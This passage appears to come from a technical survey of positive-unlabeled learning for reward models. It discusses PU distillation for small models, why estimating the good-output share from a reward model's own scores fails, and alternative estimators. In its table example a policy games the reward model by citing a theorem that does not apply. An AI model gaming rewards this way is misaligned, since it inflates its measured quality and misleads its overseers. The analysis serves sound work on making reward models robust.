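*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method as PU learning, but the method doesn't use the fraction of outputs that are good. For each question, a large teacher model writes one answer, which serves as the positive. The small model being trained writes several answers, which are unlabelled. It scores each of these with the teacher's answer in view, then scores the teacher's answer in the same way.

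The difference r between an answer's score and the teacher's score sets the answer's weight, which is proportional to

σ(γr)·exp(r/τ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour high scores. The weights for each question are scaled to add up to 1, and training moves the small model's probabilities for its answers towards them.

This scaling removes information about what fraction of the answers are good. Four answers each get a weight of 0.25 whether they are all as good as the teacher's or all equally bad. The logistic factor doesn't estimate quality either, because an answer that scores as well as the teacher's gets 0.5. The method therefore avoids errors in η but provides no figure for tracking progress or setting a threshold.

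On geometry problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 72.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o, as judged by a larger language model that could see the correct answer. Training the small model further to copy the teacher's answers gave a win rate of 67.8%, and using the same self-assigned scores as ordinary rewards gave 62.8%. The weighting seems to help, but the small model still scores its own answers, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may judge them poorly.

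### Reading the share from the reward model's own scores

A developer can't improve η by repeatedly replacing it with the reward model's average score on policy samples and retraining, as long as η is no higher than κ*. In that range, a well-fitted PU loss produces an average score equal to the old η, much as in Xu and Denil's lifting task. For example, if the assumed share is 0.2, the average score is 0.2 even if 80% of the outputs are good.

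The loop is informative only when the policy changes between readings, and then its estimate can be too high or too low. The next table shows the three kinds of solution for two cases. In both, the reward model started with the correct share, 0.20 in the first and 0.60 in the second.

| Change in the policy | True share now | Average score from the old reward model | Average after retraining with that value |
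|---|---|---|---|
| More good solutions, of the same kinds | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| All bad solutions now cite a theorem that doesn't apply | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

In the first row, the policy improves, but the estimate lags behind the true fraction of good outputs. Retraining the reward model with 0.57 produces the same estimate, so it stays at 0.57 until the policy changes again.

In the second row, the policy has learned only that citing a theorem scores 0.79 while skipping the step scores 0. The average score rises to 0.85 even though no more solutions are correct. A reward model retrained with η = 0.85 gives solutions that cite a theorem a score of 0.61, although only 43% of them are good. Retraining with the true share of good solutions would have lowered their score to 0.43. Using the inflated estimate therefore weakens the correction when the policy is exploiting the reward model.

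If the policy then stayed the same and each reward model reached the capped formula, further readings would fall back towards κ*, which is 0.60 here. DEDPUL relies on this fall when it starts its search at 1. The non-negative loss doesn't guarantee it, because with η = 0.85, full proofs can score so close to 1 that citing solutions may score 0.99 without increasing the loss. The next reading would then be close to 1.

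Choosing η by minimising the loss fails for a related reason. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that both PU losses reach zero when η is 1 and every output gets the same high score. The loss on held-out data has the same trivial minimum, so cross-validation doesn't help. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 0.46 at η = 0.3, 0.20 at the true value of 0.6, and 0 at η = 1.

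Alternating between training a classifier and estimating the share can still work if the estimate comes from something other than the average score. *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) proposed a scheme of this general kind, and Garg and colleagues' (TED)ⁿ is another. The estimate in (TED)ⁿ depends on how the scores rank the outputs, not on how high the scores are, so an η that is too low doesn't by itself produce a low estimate. In the first row of the table, (TED)ⁿ would return the correct 0.80 whatever η the reward model used.

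However, Garg and colleagues tested it on fixed datasets, and Xu and Denil never updated η, although their policy did change. A cautious developer would train a separate classifier only to tell demonstrations from policy samples, then use it to estimate the share of good outputs on samples that the reward model hasn't seen. Xu and Denil's test on known successes and failures is also a useful check after each update. If the scores of recently graded failures rise when η does, the new value is probably too high. The failures should be recent because an older set may not include the policy's newest kinds of failure.
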